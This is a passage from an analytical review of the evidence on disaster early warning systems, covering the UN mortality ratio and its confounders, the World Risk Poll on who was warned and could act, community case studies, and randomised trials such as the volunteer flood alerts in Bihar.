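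The UN has become more confident in its publications about what the ratio means. In 2022 the report described it as "evidence suggesting" a link and noted gaps in the data. By 2025 WMO listed it under the finding that early warning systems save lives, and UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* said the systems were "demonstrably saving lives". The method published in 2022 compares two groups without adjusting for any other differences between them.

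Income is the most obvious of those differences. Rich countries can afford radar and round-the-clock warning centres, but they also have stronger houses, better roads and more hospitals, which save lives even without a warning. As an invented example, suppose that warnings save nobody and that disasters kill 0.5 people per 100,000 each year in rich countries and 5 in poor ones. If 95% of people in the high-scoring group live in rich countries, but only 10% of those in the low-scoring group do, the annual death rate is 0.7 per 100,000 in the high-scoring group and 4.6 in the low-scoring group. Income alone would then produce a ratio of 6.3, slightly more than the UN's.

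The quality of government could have the same effect. UNDRR found in its 2025 edition that warning systems were more comprehensive where disaster strategies were more advanced, and it makes a similar point about governance in its annual report for 2025. A government that runs a good warning service probably also enforces its building code and keeps people from settling on the flood plain.

The mix of hazards also affects these death rates. According to UNDRR's *Indicators and their linkages to the SDGs*, the mortality figures cover disasters of every kind, including earthquakes, for which a warning gives seconds at best. One catastrophe can dominate a group's average. If the low-scoring countries had a combined population of 500 million, a single earthquake that killed 100,000 people would add about 1.2 deaths per 100,000 to their yearly rate over the 17 years, twice the high-scoring group's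 total rate.

Even for hazards that allow a warning, a country's warning system may not suit the event. In 2018, Indonesia's tsunami warning system, which monitored earthquakes, did not detect a tsunami in the Sunda Strait that followed a volcanic eruption and a landslide. That same year, forecasters in India predicted the track and strength of Cyclone Titli well, but the cyclone and accompanying floods killed 89 people.

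The scores and deaths also cover different periods. Governments began to report scores in 2015, but the 2022 comparison includes deaths from as early as 2005. If a country built an excellent warning system in response to a terrible flood in 2007, the comparison counts the flood's deaths against that system, which would make warnings look less effective than they are. Poor record-keeping would also understate the benefit of warnings, rather than exaggerate it, if the countries with the weakest systems also leave the most deaths unrecorded.

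The number of people affected provides a rough check on how much of the gap in deaths warnings might explain. It includes people who were injured or fell ill, lost their livelihoods, or had their homes damaged or destroyed. Warnings can help people escape a flood but seldom keep water out of their homes, so they should reduce deaths much more than the number of people affected. The 3.2-fold gap in people affected therefore suggests that the high-scoring countries also have better buildings, stronger flood defences or milder hazards. If those advantages reduced deaths by the same factor, the gap left for warnings to explain would be about 1.9 (6.1/3.2). This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether the factor is the same for both, but it shows how far the 6.1 figure could fall after accounting for those advantages.

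The regional averages also fit the ratio poorly. Small island states score slightly above the world average, but their death rate is nearly four times as high. The least developed countries score lowest but lose fewer people than either of the other two groups. The islands' figures should be read with some caution, because fewer than half of these states report having a system and their combined population is so small that one cyclone can change the average.

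Changes over time support the UN's claim somewhat better. Reported disaster deaths fell from 2.12 per 100,000 people a year in 2005–2014 to 0.75 in 2016–2025, while the number of people affected doubled. The spread of warnings that save lives but not houses would produce that pattern, but so would a decade with fewer great catastrophes and more thorough reporting of minor damage.

The figures are consistent with warnings having either a large or a small effect on deaths, so they do not justify telling a government that raising its score above 0.5 will cut deaths to a sixth.

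### Comparisons within one country

Comparing places within one country removes some of these difficulties, because the places share a government, a weather service and a way of counting the dead. Indonesia suits this kind of comparison because it has many disasters and its statistical office records which villages have a warning system.

Such a comparison still has to account for why some places have a system and others do not. Ar Rifqiy (2026), of the statistical office in Maluku province, notes that provision is uneven and looks for what determines it across all 514 Indonesian regencies and cities. The study covers warning systems, evacuation signs, safety equipment and maintained waterways, and uses the 2024 village statistics, an official disaster risk index and socio-economic data.

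The direction of the bias depends on why some villages get warning systems before others. If systems go first to the most dangerous villages, those villages may have more deaths than their neighbours even when the warnings work. If they go first to villages with money and an energetic head, those villages would probably have fewer deaths than their neighbours even without the systems. Researchers can adjust for visible advantages such as roads, evacuation routes and clinics, but the severity of the local hazard, the memory of earlier disasters and the quality of local leadership are harder to record. Adjusting for evacuation routes also removes some of the benefit of a complete system, because the routes are part of response capacity. The resulting estimate is closer to the value of the siren alone.

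### A day's notice and 30% less damage

UNDRR's web page on Early Warnings for All states that 24 hours of early warning can cut the ensuing damage by 30%, a statistic that often appears beside the mortality ratio. The page gives no source and does not specify the hazard, the country, the kind of damage, or whether the comparison is with a shorter warning or with none.

These details affect how much a day's warning saves. A day is enough time to move a car or a shop's stock, but a building cannot be moved. For a shopkeeper, the 30% figure would be right if movable goods made up 30% of the likely loss and all of them reached the upper floor. A farmer with a standing crop might save almost nothing. In the flood model by Sawada and colleagues, a warning reduces damage by 0 to 80%, depending on how prepared people are, and a 30% cut corresponds to a preparedness of only 0.22 on a scale from 0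 to 1. That range is an assumption of the model, but it reflects the fact that the saving depends on more than the hours of warning. Without a source, the 30% is at most a rough illustration, and a finance ministry should not use it in a cost-benefit calculation.

The same page says that investing $800 million in warning systems in developing countries would avoid losses of $3 billion to $16 billion a year. The range is wide, and the page cites no source for this claim either.

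### What the money buys

Guterres said in November 2026 that the initiative had mobilised about $2 billion since 2022 and that around 160 countries were receiving support. The $2 billion is about two-thirds of the $3.1 billion that the action plan sought for 2023 to 2027, if both figures count the same kind of spending. Divided equally among the 160 countries, it would be about $12.5 million each over four years.

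Planning has moved more slowly than fundraising. By the 2025 edition, 41 countries had held national workshops and examined the gaps in their systems, but only 17 had finished a national implementation plan. WMO also found that donors do not always fund long-term operation and maintenance. If nobody repairs a river gauge, it will stop sending readings, but the country's score may not change until the government next reports.

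UNDRR, WMO and nine international financial institutions set up the Global Observatory for Early Warning Systems Investments in 2024 to track funding. It sorts projects by the element of the warning system they support and separates equipment and buildings from activities such as training and planning.

In one small programme, the lead agencies' shares of the money did not match the action plan. CREWS (2026), a fund for warning systems in poor and vulnerable countries, reports spending $5.46 million on a programme to speed up Early Warnings for All. UNDRR, which leads on risk knowledge, received 38% of this, WMO received 27%, and the telecommunication union and the IFRC received about 16% each. The plan had intended 12% for risk knowledge and 32% for response capacity. Extra money for risk knowledge makes sense because that element has the lowest scores, but the IFRC, which leads on response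 capacity, received only half the share the plan intended for that work. However, the agencies' shares are an imperfect guide to spending on each element, and the programme amounts to less than 0.3% of the $2 billion.

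## Surveys and community studies of who was warned and who could act

Governments' scores describe the warning systems that countries say they have, so researchers have to ask people what the warnings did for them. The largest such survey is the World Risk Poll, which the polling company Gallup runs every two years for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a London-based safety charity. In 2025 Gallup asked for the first time whether people who received a warning before a disaster had been able to act on it.

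Lloyd's Register Foundation's *From alert to agency*, published in October 2026, reports that 80% of people who had experienced a disaster in the previous five years had received at least one warning beforehand. Of those warned, 64% said they had been able to act because of it. So out of every 100 people who had experienced a disaster, about 51 received a warning and could act, 29 received one but could not act, and 20 received none.

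Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Warned but not ready, global poll finds* estimates that disasters affected 1.1 billion adults in those five years, about one adult in five. Almost 220 million of them received no warning. By the same proportions, about 320 million more received a warning they could not use.

Of the adults who received no warning, 77% (about 170 million) owned a mobile phone. A government that measures dissemination by the reach of text alerts could count many of them as covered.

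### How Gallup put the questions

According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), Gallup surveyed 143,459 people aged 15 or over in 140 countries and territories. Interviewers visited people at home in 93 of these countries and territories and telephoned them in 46, while respondents in China filled in a form online. Most national samples had about 1,000 people, and Gallup weighted the world figures by population.

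The sample leaves out some of the people whom warnings are least likely to reach. Interviewers may skip dangerous districts, thinly populated islands and areas reachable only on foot, by animal or by small boat. Gallup also excludes institutions, so the inmates of the San Mateo jail would not have been eligible. Response rates range from a median of 73% in southern Africa to 3% in northern and western Europe. The Chinese respondents were volunteers from commercial online panels, who probably find it easier than most to receive a warning over the internet. Their answers carry a lot of weight in the world average because China's population is so large.

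According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025), Gallup asked people to think of the disaster that had affected them most in the past five years, and whether they had received advance warning of it through any of eight channels: the internet, radio, television, newspapers or magazines, text messages, WhatsApp, billboards, and megaphones or loudspeakers. The list omits word of mouth, so if the last family in the imaginary river town had been warned only by volunteers knocking on their door, the poll would have counted them as unwarned. The 20 in 100 without a warning may also include people whose worst disaster was an earthquake, for which nobody could have given them useful notice.

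The follow-up question was whether people had been "able to take any action" before the disaster as a result of the warning. People could answer yes whether they had evacuated a whole household or carried a chair indoors. Those who answered no might have lacked bus fare, disbelieved the forecast, or lived in a house that was already safe. The question combines several stages of the probability chain, so the answers do not show at which stage the 29 in 100 dropped out.

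People also had to remember events from up to five years earlier. Someone who moved the furniture upstairs after a radio bulletin is more likely to remember the bulletin than someone who ignored it, which would make warnings look more effective than they were.

The poll is weak evidence of whether warnings save lives, because Gallup can interview only survivors. At the world death rate that UNDRR reports, disasters kill about 4 in every 100,000 people over five years, while about 20,000 in every 100,000 adults say a disaster affected them, or roughly one death for every 5,000 people affected. Even if everyone who died had been warned but unable to act, including them would hardly change the 64%.

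Figures for single countries are rough. In a country with average exposure, about 200 of 1,000 respondents would have experienced a disaster and about 160 would have received a warning. With 160 answers, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Interviewing people in clusters would raise the margin to about 11 points, assuming the size of effect that Lloyd's Register Foundation uses as its example.

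Comparisons with earlier polls are also difficult. Gallup's *Early Warnings Before Disasters* reports that 70% of people had received a warning in the 2023 poll, ten points lower than in 2025. But in 2023 Gallup asked about the most recent disaster instead of the most serious one, and offered four sources of warning instead of eight channels. Forecasters are probably more likely to warn of a severe storm than a mild one, and a longer list helps people remember warnings they received. Either change could account for part of the rise.

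### Income, channels, plans and confidence

Central and Western Africa was the only region where fewer than half of those affected (47%) had received a warning. The ability to act on a warning varied with national income. According to UNDRR's *Bridging the early warning to action gap requires building resilience at home* (2026), 48% of people who received a warning in low-income countries could act, as could 47% in lower-middle-income countries, compared with 75% in upper-middle-income countries and 71% in high-income countries.

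Nearly all the difference in ability to act is between the two poorer income groups and the two richer ones, so ability does not rise steadily with income. The upper-middle-income figure may be less reliable, because if the poll places China in that group, as the World Bank long has, much of the figure comes from volunteers on online panels.

People who received a warning through more channels were also more likely to be able to act. The share who could act was 37% with one channel, 51% with two and 64% with three. Among everyone who received a warning, the share was also 64%, so it must have been higher for people with four or more channels.

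Lloyd's Register Foundation concludes that repeating a warning across channels is key. Mileti and Sorensen's review supports this to some extent, since it found that people spend less time checking a warning they hear repeatedly. But other factors could also explain a link between receiving warnings on several channels and acting on them. A household with a television, a radio and a smartphone probably also has more money. A cyclone that forecasters see coming for days allows time both for warnings on every channel and for action, while a flash flood may allow time for neither. And people who already intend to act may look for a second source to confirm the first.

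If each channel independently gave people a 37% chance of acting, 60% of people would act with two channels and 75% with three. The actual figures are lower, perhaps because some people cannot act however often they hear the warning.

The largest differences in the poll are in household plans and agency, the poll's term for people's belief that they could do something to protect themselves or their families. The table shows what share of the people who received a warning could act.

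| | Sense of agency | No sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Household has a plan | 83% | 50% |
| No household plan | 60% | 27% |

Having a plan is associated with an extra 23 percentage points and having a sense of agency with an extra 33, and each difference is the same with or without the other. The two add up to the full 56-point gap between people with neither (27%) and people with both (83%), so there is no sign that either works better in combination with the other.

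The poll cannot establish UNDRR's claim that preparedness and agency "make a substantial difference". Gallup asked people about a past disaster, and then about their preparedness and agency in a future one. A woman who got her family out of a flood in 2023 has good reason to believe in 2025 that she could do it again. Her confidence would then result from having acted, and her plan may too.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 people receive a warning, none has a plan, and 60 manage to act. Afterwards, 30 of those 60 make a plan, as do 10 of the other 40. An interviewer who arrives two years later will find 40 people with plans, of whom 30 (75%) had acted, and 60 without, of whom 30 (50%) had acted. The gap of 25 points is slightly larger than the one in the poll, although nobody had a plan when the warning came.

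Money could produce the same pattern, because a family with savings and a car can both make a realistic plan and carry it out. Plans probably help some people, since a family that has already agreed where to go does not have to decide during the emergency. To measure how much plans help, researchers would need to record who had one before the disaster, and preferably assign help with planning at random.

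Measures of household preparedness can also improve even if no household is more able to leave its home. UNDRR reports that household resilience rose by 13 points in Algeria and nine in Nigeria between 2021 and 2025. The index behind these figures combines savings, disaster plans, and access to phones and the internet, so better internet access alone can raise a country's score.

### More warnings or more ability to act

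The poll allows a rough comparison between warning more people and helping more of those warned to act. At present, about 80 of every 100 people affected by a disaster receive a warning, and 64% of those 80 can act, which is about 51 people. If everyone received a warning and 64% could still act, the number would rise to 64. If 80 people were still warned but 83% of them could act, the rate among people with both a plan and a sense of agency, it would rise to about 66. Doing both would raise it to 83.

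The two policies look almost equal on these figures, but both estimates are probably too high. People who receive no warning are more likely to live in poor countries, so they may be less able to act than those who do. If only 48% of them could act, as in low-income countries, warning everyone would bring the total to 61. The estimate for the second policy assumes that plans and confidence cause the higher rate. If they account for only half of the difference between 64% and 83%, the total would be 59.

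Whether wider coverage or a greater ability to act would help more people also varies by place. In Central and Western Africa, 47% of people received a warning. If about 48% of those could act on it, only 23 in 100 people had a warning they could use. Warning everyone there would raise that figure to 48. If coverage stayed the same but 83% of those warned could act, it would reach only 39. In a rich country where nearly everyone already receives a warning, wider coverage would add little. These figures exclude costs, and sending a text message costs far less than building a road.

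### Fifteen studies of communities at the last mile

The poll shows roughly how many people could not act, but not why. Small studies of particular communities give more detail about the reasons. *Strengthening Early Warning Systems for All* (Tozier de la Poterie, Villatoro and colleagues, 2025) brings together 15 such studies that the Global Disaster Preparedness Center, a Red Cross research and training body, supported in 14 countries in 2023 and 2024. Four were about remote rural communities, five were about people in poverty or with insecure livelihoods, three were about people with disabilities or chronic illnesses, and three were about women or traditional and indigenous communities.

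The largest barriers in these studies may not be the largest worldwide, because the researchers chose places where they expected warnings to fail. The synthesis also seldom says how many people the researchers interviewed or how they chose them. The Center paid for the studies, published the synthesis and employs one of its four authors. The main conclusion, that involving communities is the strongest predictor of whether they heed warnings, was already the Center's working principle. The synthesis includes no statistical comparison to support the word "predictor". The studies are more useful for learning what can go wrong.

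#### Heat alerts in two Nigerian cities

For *Utilization of Heat Early Warning Resources Within Slum Communities in Nigeria*, Adegun, Morakinyo and Elias (2024) surveyed 637 residents of informal settlements, 364 in Akure and 273 in Lagos, and held group discussions. *Towards Effective Early Warning, Early Action for Heat Resilience within Informal Settlements* (Adegun, 2026) reports that only 38.1% of the residents knew about existing heat warnings.

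Some residents who knew of the forecasts gave reasons for ignoring them. A barrow pusher in Akure said that God decides the weather and that no forecast is certain. Another resident said that "the heat of the pocket", meaning lack of money, was worse than the heat of the weather. A third said that someone wondering what to eat tomorrow has no time to think about the temperature.

The team then built a warning service. Each day they combined the next day's forecast maximum temperature and humidity into a heat index, which estimates how hot the air will feel. They texted the result, with advice on what to do, in English and a local language. The messages went to 175 people in Lagos and 151 in Akure for 38 days in January and February 2024. Posters in the settlements also gave advice.

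In group discussions and interviews afterwards, recipients said they were drinking more water, bathing more often and avoiding the midday sun. One man who did strenuous outdoor work reported "tremendous changes" from drinking water and taking showers. People who did not understand a message asked community leaders to explain it. Another man nearly blocked the messages because there were too many, but decided they were useful and kept receiving them.

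These answers are encouraging, but they come from volunteers who had given the researchers their phone numbers and were now telling the same researchers how the service had gone. The discussions do not show how many people changed their habits, or whether the alerts improved their health. The pilot also did little to test the complaint about money, because advice such as drinking water costs a labourer much less to follow than staying at home for the day.

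In the earlier survey, residents had rated radio highest as a source of heat warnings (4.3 out of 5), followed by warnings in person (4.0) and text messages (3.9). Websites came last (1.8). Younger and better-educated residents preferred text messages, while older residents preferred radio, telephone calls and printed pictures. A service that relies on texts therefore suits the young better than the old, who are generally at greater risk from heat. After the pilot, several participants asked for the alerts to go out on the radio.

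#### Fishers in Kerala

Max Martin studied traditional fishers in Thiruvananthapuram district in Kerala, south-western India. They check forecasts on their phones and combine them with their own knowledge of wind, waves, currents and the stability of their boats. They understand the hazard well, but many still go to sea after a warning, some without life jackets.

According to Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues, official announcements about wind and waves were so frequent that the fishers began to ignore them, and some waited until the sea was visibly rough. They also had an economic reason to do so, since staying ashore means losing a day's income for certain, while the storm may never come. This is the cost-loss rule in practice, and a family with no savings may miss a meal if it loses a day's work. Fewer and more local warnings might restore the fishers' attention, but they would not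 replace the lost income.

#### Women in Odisha

On the opposite coast of India, Chinmayee Mishra and Biswajeet Mohapatra asked poor women in Odisha's Puri district, which Cyclone Fani had struck, about their experience of warnings. They quote one answer in their study's title: "Disasters can't happen here. Lord Jagannath will save us". Jagannath is the Hindu god whose main temple is in Puri.

Religion was only part of the explanation. The women had learned from earlier, weaker cyclones that cyclones were survivable. They took the danger more seriously after a devastating one. Some never received the warning, including adolescent girls with impaired hearing. Pregnant women often could not leave for a health centre without their husbands' agreement. Officials had no way to hear back from residents and did not realise how much religious belief shaped how people saw the risk.

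#### People with disabilities near Mount Merapi

Pradytia Putri Pertiwi and colleagues studied villages around Merapi, an active volcano on the Indonesian island of Java, from the point of view of residents with disabilities. Sirens warn of an eruption, but residents also pass on warnings by word of mouth, a practice called *gethok tular*. The head of a sub-village often starts the chain. In one village, an organisation of people with disabilities relayed official warnings to its members' homes. In another, such an organisation met regularly with families and carers to prepare for an eruption.

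One resident said they knew the evacuation route but doubted they could leave in time if their carer was away. In the World Risk Poll, this person might count as having a plan but no sense of agency. More encouragement would not help, because the household needs a second person who can come when the siren sounds. Some evacuation centres also lacked facilities for people with disabilities, so those who reached one could still find it unsuitable.

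#### Floods in southern Malawi

In Makhuwira, in Malawi's Chikwawa district, Charles Chunga and Mtafu Manda asked households what they had done before Cyclone Freddy's floods. Volunteers used the village civil protection committees' phones, bicycles and protective clothing to warn some households that might otherwise have heard nothing. But 70% of the households surveyed said financial support would help them prepare their homes and evacuate.

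That figure shows a widespread shortage of money, but not that money was the main obstacle, since most poor households would tell an interviewer that financial support would help. The study also found late warnings and overcrowded shelters, which money given to individual households would not fix.

### The barriers, element by element

Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues list which studies mentioned each factor as a help or a hindrance. The counts below come from adding up those entries.

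| Element | Factor | Studies mentioning it, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk knowledge | Past experience and culture | 8 |
| Risk knowledge | Community involvement and training | 5 |
| Monitoring and forecasting | Availability and quality of data | 5 |
| Monitoring and forecasting | Link between forecasts and local effects | 2 |
| Dissemination and communication | Trust in the source | 15 |
| Dissemination and communication | Plain language and accessible formats | 15 |
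| Dissemination and communication | Several channels | 13 |
| Response capacity | Enough time | 13 |
| Response capacity | Money, materials and help | 12 |
| Response capacity | Knowing what to do | 11 |

Few teams examined forecasting because the Center had asked for research on whether people could receive, understand and act on warnings. The low numbers for the first two elements therefore do not mean that those elements work well. Risk knowledge is the weakest element in the UN's country scores.

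Residents had gaps in their risk knowledge where they had experienced only mild events or where nobody had discussed the danger with them. In Namibia's Zambezi region, agencies did not involve residents in assessing risks or mapping evacuation routes. Elsewhere, local knowledge was becoming less reliable. Farmers in Eswatini said the seasonal rains no longer came when expected, and people in Bangladesh and Ethiopia feared that traditional signs had lost their accuracy as the climate changed.

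People usually complained that forecasts were too general. Residents of Kolwa East, in Kisumu County, Kenya, wanted to know what a flood would do in their own area. A forecast for the whole county does little to help them decide whether to move. Forecasts are this general partly because there are too few stations and trained staff, and better wording cannot make up for that. In some places, rubbish in the water channels also interfered with the measurements.

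Messages failed because of their language, format and channel. Technical terms confused people in several countries, and written messages excluded those who could not read them. Some residents in Brazil and Nepal mistook genuine alerts for advertising or messages from the phone company. In Nepal, people with chronic illnesses wanted alerts to include emergency health contacts, which standard flood warnings leave out.

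No channel reached everyone. Eight studies recorded people hearing warnings by word of mouth or at meetings, seven by loudspeaker and seven by television. Five recorded warnings by radio, five by text message and five through churches or mosques, but only one by social media. In two places, people used drums or gunshots. In communities like these, the World Risk Poll may count people as unwarned when their neighbours had told them in good time. But word of mouth can miss people who have few contacts or cannot leave the house.

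Distrust had several causes. Residents in Nepal and Kenya, and women in Odisha, mentioned false alarms or inconsistent warnings. The Kerala fishers and the Nigerian residents grew tired of frequent messages, while flood alerts in Malawi were too rare to hold people's attention. The reports of false alarms add to the evidence for a cry wolf effect, but they are people's own explanations. The studies did not measure whether those people responded less to the next warning.

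Poverty limited what people could do even when everything else had worked. Leaving means paying for transport, losing pay and putting possessions at risk. Fear of looting kept some people at home in Kenya, India and Bangladesh. Those who could afford the journey did not always want to go to a shelter, and they described shelters as far away, crowded, short of supplies or unsafe. In Kenya, some people faced cultural taboos against sharing a shelter with certain groups.

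Overcoming many of these obstacles takes continuing work as well as money. In Namibia, response drills and evacuation training stopped when project funding ended. In Kenya, officials said they had involved the community, and local preparedness groups existed on paper, but residents did not know how the warning system worked or what to do. A government could cite such groups as evidence of response capacity, and only a visit to the residents would reveal the problem.

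## Trials and controlled comparisons of warnings

Interviews can reveal why people did not act on a warning, but finding out what would have changed the outcome requires comparing people who received extra help with similar people who did not. Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity behind the World Risk Poll, also runs the Global Safety Evidence Centre. In 2026 the centre finished a systematic review of whether early warning systems reduce the harm from extreme weather. In a systematic review, researchers search the literature under rules they set beforehand, so that they cannot simply pick the studies they like.

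Kumah's *Building the evidence on effective early warning systems* sets out the review's five questions: whether the systems reduce harm and for whom, which components are associated with lower losses of life and property, whether the systems are worth the cost, what helps or hinders them in practice, and what their users think of them. The team sought unpublished reports from agencies as well as journal articles. This should reduce the bias towards success stories, although agencies have little reason to share evaluations of systems that failed.

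White, who works for a partnership that promotes action ahead of disasters, writes in *Do early warning systems work?* that the reviewers found around 25,000 studies related to early warnings, but only 111 met their criteria. Probably even fewer measured an effect on deaths or losses, since the review's questions also include barriers and users' opinions. White answers the title's question with "It depends", and writes that people in the field hold a core assumption "that no one really questions", which is that better warnings save lives and livelihoods.

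Kumah was more definite when announcing the review, describing early warning systems as "proven, cost-effective" before the team had results. UNDRR claims on its page that a day's notice cuts damage by 30%. Kumah identifies the source as a 2019 report by the Global Commission on Adaptation but gives no further details about the figure.

There is little economic evidence on community measures. *Economic Evidence for Proactive Management of Extreme Weather Disaster Risks* (Lynch, 2026) reviewed 53 peer-reviewed studies from 2015 to 2025, and its scope was wider than warnings. Of the 32 studies that examined whether a measure paid off, 15 were favourable, 15 mixed or conditional, one unfavourable and one unclear. None of the 32 covered a community-based strategy. Twenty-three studies, including two of the 32, examined what people would pay for protection, and all found some demand. Lynch points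 out that demand for a measure does not establish that it works.

### Drills in 32 Sri Lankan villages

Because tsunamis are too rare to wait for, LIRNEasia, a communications policy research organisation, used drills to test warning systems. Its HazInfo project began in December 2005, a year after the Indian Ocean tsunami, in partnership with Sarvodaya, Sri Lanka's largest community organisation. According to LIRNEasia's *Last Mile Hazard Warning Pilot Project* (2007), the team chose 32 tsunami-hit villages with active Sarvodaya societies, trained 16 of them to respond and evacuate, and put warning devices in 28 picked at random. Four villages served as controls.

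Waidyanatha, Gow and Anderson (2008), in *Community-based Hazard Warning in Sri Lanka*, compared five devices for sending warnings from a Sarvodaya hub to villages: a satellite radio, an alarm set off by text message, a mobile phone, a fixed wireless phone, and a computer with a satellite dish. Hub staff watched for threats around the clock and warned a trained resident in each village, who activated the village's emergency plan. A team of neighbours then spread the warning by word of mouth, temple bell or loudspeaker. The researchers wanted each device to run for 16 hours on its battery, but the alarm lasted four hours and the satellite radio eight. *Two complementary mobile technologies for disaster warning* reports the project's conclusion that mobile phones were a reliable, effective and affordable way to alert villages.

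The drills also exposed a delay at the hub. Gow, Anderson and Waidyanatha, in *Common Alerting Protocol Message Broker for Last-Mile Hazard Warning System*, measured the hub's reliability with the formula

R = 1 − T₀ / T

where T₀ is the time the hub takes to process a warning and send it on, and T is the time between the start of the hazard and its arrival. The hub averaged 78%, against a target of 95%. In a tsunami like that of 2004, which gave Sri Lanka about 90 minutes, a score of 78% means that relaying the message takes 20 minutes, compared with four and a half at the target. The score depends on the hazard as well as the staff, since the same 20 minutes would score 97% for a flood twelve hours away.

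Most of the delay came from using several channels. Each had its own software and password, so the person on duty had to log in and enter the same warning repeatedly, and reliability dropped as the number of channels grew. In March 2007, a series of telephone calls delayed one drill. Gow and colleagues recommended a single program that would send one message to every device. Their results qualify the usual advice to warn people through several channels, because without such a program each extra channel uses up lead time. Real warnings might also take longer than the drills, because staff sent most of the practice messages in English without having to translate them into Sinhala and Tamil.

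HazInfo was much less suited to measuring the effect of training. If half of the 16 untrained villages had evacuated in time, at least 15 of the 16 trained villages would have had to do so for the difference to pass the usual statistical test. With only four control villages, the effect of having a device would be even harder to detect. Waidyanatha (2007), in *Last-Mile Hazard Warning System in Sri Lanka*, also expected better-organised villages to respond better, but such villages may have other advantages. All 32 villages already had active local societies, so the results may not apply to villages without one.

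According to LIRNEasia, the technology and the organisation worked as designed, and the main difficulty was finding money to keep the system running.

### Volunteers and flood alerts in Bihar

The Indian state of Bihar floods often enough for researchers to test warnings during real floods. Google sends flood alerts to Android phones there, but few rural people have smartphones. *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, cites a 2019 survey in which about one in five people in flood-affected villages used a smartphone.

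Jagnani and Pande (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, registered a trial of using volunteers to relay flood alerts. A computer divided 319 panchayats, local councils that each cover two to five villages, into 160 with volunteers and 159 without. The volunteers were trained and paid, and they passed on each alert by loudspeaker, telephone, text message and home visits. Android users in all 319 panchayats could receive Google's alerts directly, so the trial measures the effect of adding volunteers to phone alerts.

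*The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025), by the research company IDinsight, gives early results from a survey of 5,582 households conducted after the 2023 floods. The table compares households in communities with volunteers to those in communities without.

| Effect of having volunteers | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts per household | 2.40 | 3.52 |
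| More likely to receive any alert | 26% | 71% |
| More likely to receive an alert before the water | 45% | 83% |
| More likely to trust alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

The extra alerts are increases of 294% and 503%, which implies that households without volunteers received about 0.8 alerts in 2022 and 0.7 in 2023, compared with 3.2 and 4.2 for households with them. The other rows are harder to interpret because they give only relative increases. For example, "71% more likely" could mean a rise from 10% to 17% of households, or from 50% to 86%.

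Trust was higher in the communities that received more alerts. Jagnani and Pande report in *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems* that satellite images of the flooding confirmed that the alerts were accurate. Although the fishers in Kerala had begun to ignore frequent announcements, the higher trust here suggests that frequency alone does not wear people out if the alerts are accurate and come from somebody they know.

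J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* also reports that inland households with volunteers were 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood than those without. Volunteers may matter more inland because people beside the river can watch the water themselves. Jogender Yadav, a villager who received no warning in 2022, told the researchers that "the river herself tells us when she is coming". The inland result is weaker evidence than a result for all households would be, because researchers who examine enough groups will find some differences by chance.

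The same caution applies to the economic results, which compare only the most severely flooded households, whereas the registered plan was to compare all the panchayats in one group with all those in the other. Among these households, those with volunteers scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on economic well-being, about enough to move a household from the median to the 56th percentile. They were also less likely to draw on savings, mortgage assets, cut back on essentials or take out new loans.

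Households with volunteers also spent about 6,890 rupees less on treating illness, which IDinsight reports as a 35.5% decrease, and 1,730 rupees less on treating injuries, reported as an 8.9% decrease. Both percentages imply the same starting figure of about 19,400 rupees, so they are probably shares of total medical spending. If so, spending on illness fell by more than 35.5%.

The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on the programme would save households between $12.14 and $36.43 in medical costs in a severe flood season. If severe floods came one year in five, and the programme cost the same every year but saved nothing in the other four, the average saving would fall to between $2.40 and $7.30 per dollar. That would still be a good return, and the estimate would begin to fill the gap that Lynch found in the economics of community measures.

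These figures are provisional and based on households' own reports, and interviewers reached about 79% of the sample. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but they may have become less so if the hardest-hit families were harder to find in one group than in the other. IDinsight also reports that households that received the most alerts prepared better and were healthier. However, the number of alerts each household received was not randomly assigned, and those that received the most may live nearer a volunteer or have more friends. Jagnani and Pande wrote that their first results "prove the new system's high potential for saving lives and property", but the same article lists whether the system reduced deaths and lost assets as open questions.

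### Paying people before the flood

Volunteers cannot help a household that believes the alert but cannot afford the bus fare to leave. Some aid agencies therefore send cash when a forecast reaches an agreed trigger level. An unconditional payment gives a family the means to leave or prepare if they decide it is worthwhile. It does not change the cost-loss threshold, because the cost of leaving and the loss that leaving would prevent stay the same.

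In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues report a randomised trial in Bangladesh and Nepal. One group of households received cash within days of a flood, and another received the same assistance months later, so the trial separates the value of speed from the value of the money. Early payment led to overall gains in food security and psychological well-being, rather than just moving the same benefit forward.

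*The importance of being early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2024) studied a payment in Bangladesh that arrived five days before a flood's peak. Households that received it were better off during the flood and three months later, and lost fewer assets. This comes closer to measuring protective action, since a family with five days and some cash can move its animals or buy food before prices rise. Such an evaluation is reliable only if the households that received money closely resembled the comparison households. If the comparison households received nothing, the result combines the benefit of early payment with the benefit of the money itself.

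Food security and well-being matter, but they don't measure whether more people reached safety. The trial in Bangladesh and Nepal supports paying early if an agency is going to pay at all. It does not show whether spending the same money on buses, shelters or volunteers would do more good.

### Fuller messages and better wording

In *Associations between early warning message completeness, reception mode, and protective action*, Eze, Sabela-Rikhotso and Siegmund (2026) surveyed 535 people in four communities in Ethiopia and South Africa. They asked whether warnings had included six components: timing, location, magnitude, expected impact, probability and recommended response. People who received a warning directly reported more complete messages than those who heard it from someone else, and were more likely to take protective action.

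A message could easily lose details as it passes from person to person. If each retelling had a 90% chance of preserving each component, all six would survive one retelling about half the time (0.9⁶ = 0.53) and two retellings about a quarter of the time (0.28). But the survey cannot show that missing details stopped people from acting. People who receive warnings directly may have better phones or closer ties to officials, and those who acted may remember the message better, which is also a problem in the World Risk Poll.

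The Bihar results are also evidence against treating second-hand warnings as inferior in general. Before the trial, most people there heard about floods from others in their community, and the volunteers were also intermediaries. Unlike the earlier intermediaries, the volunteers had training, a phone that received the alert, and a reason to tell everyone.

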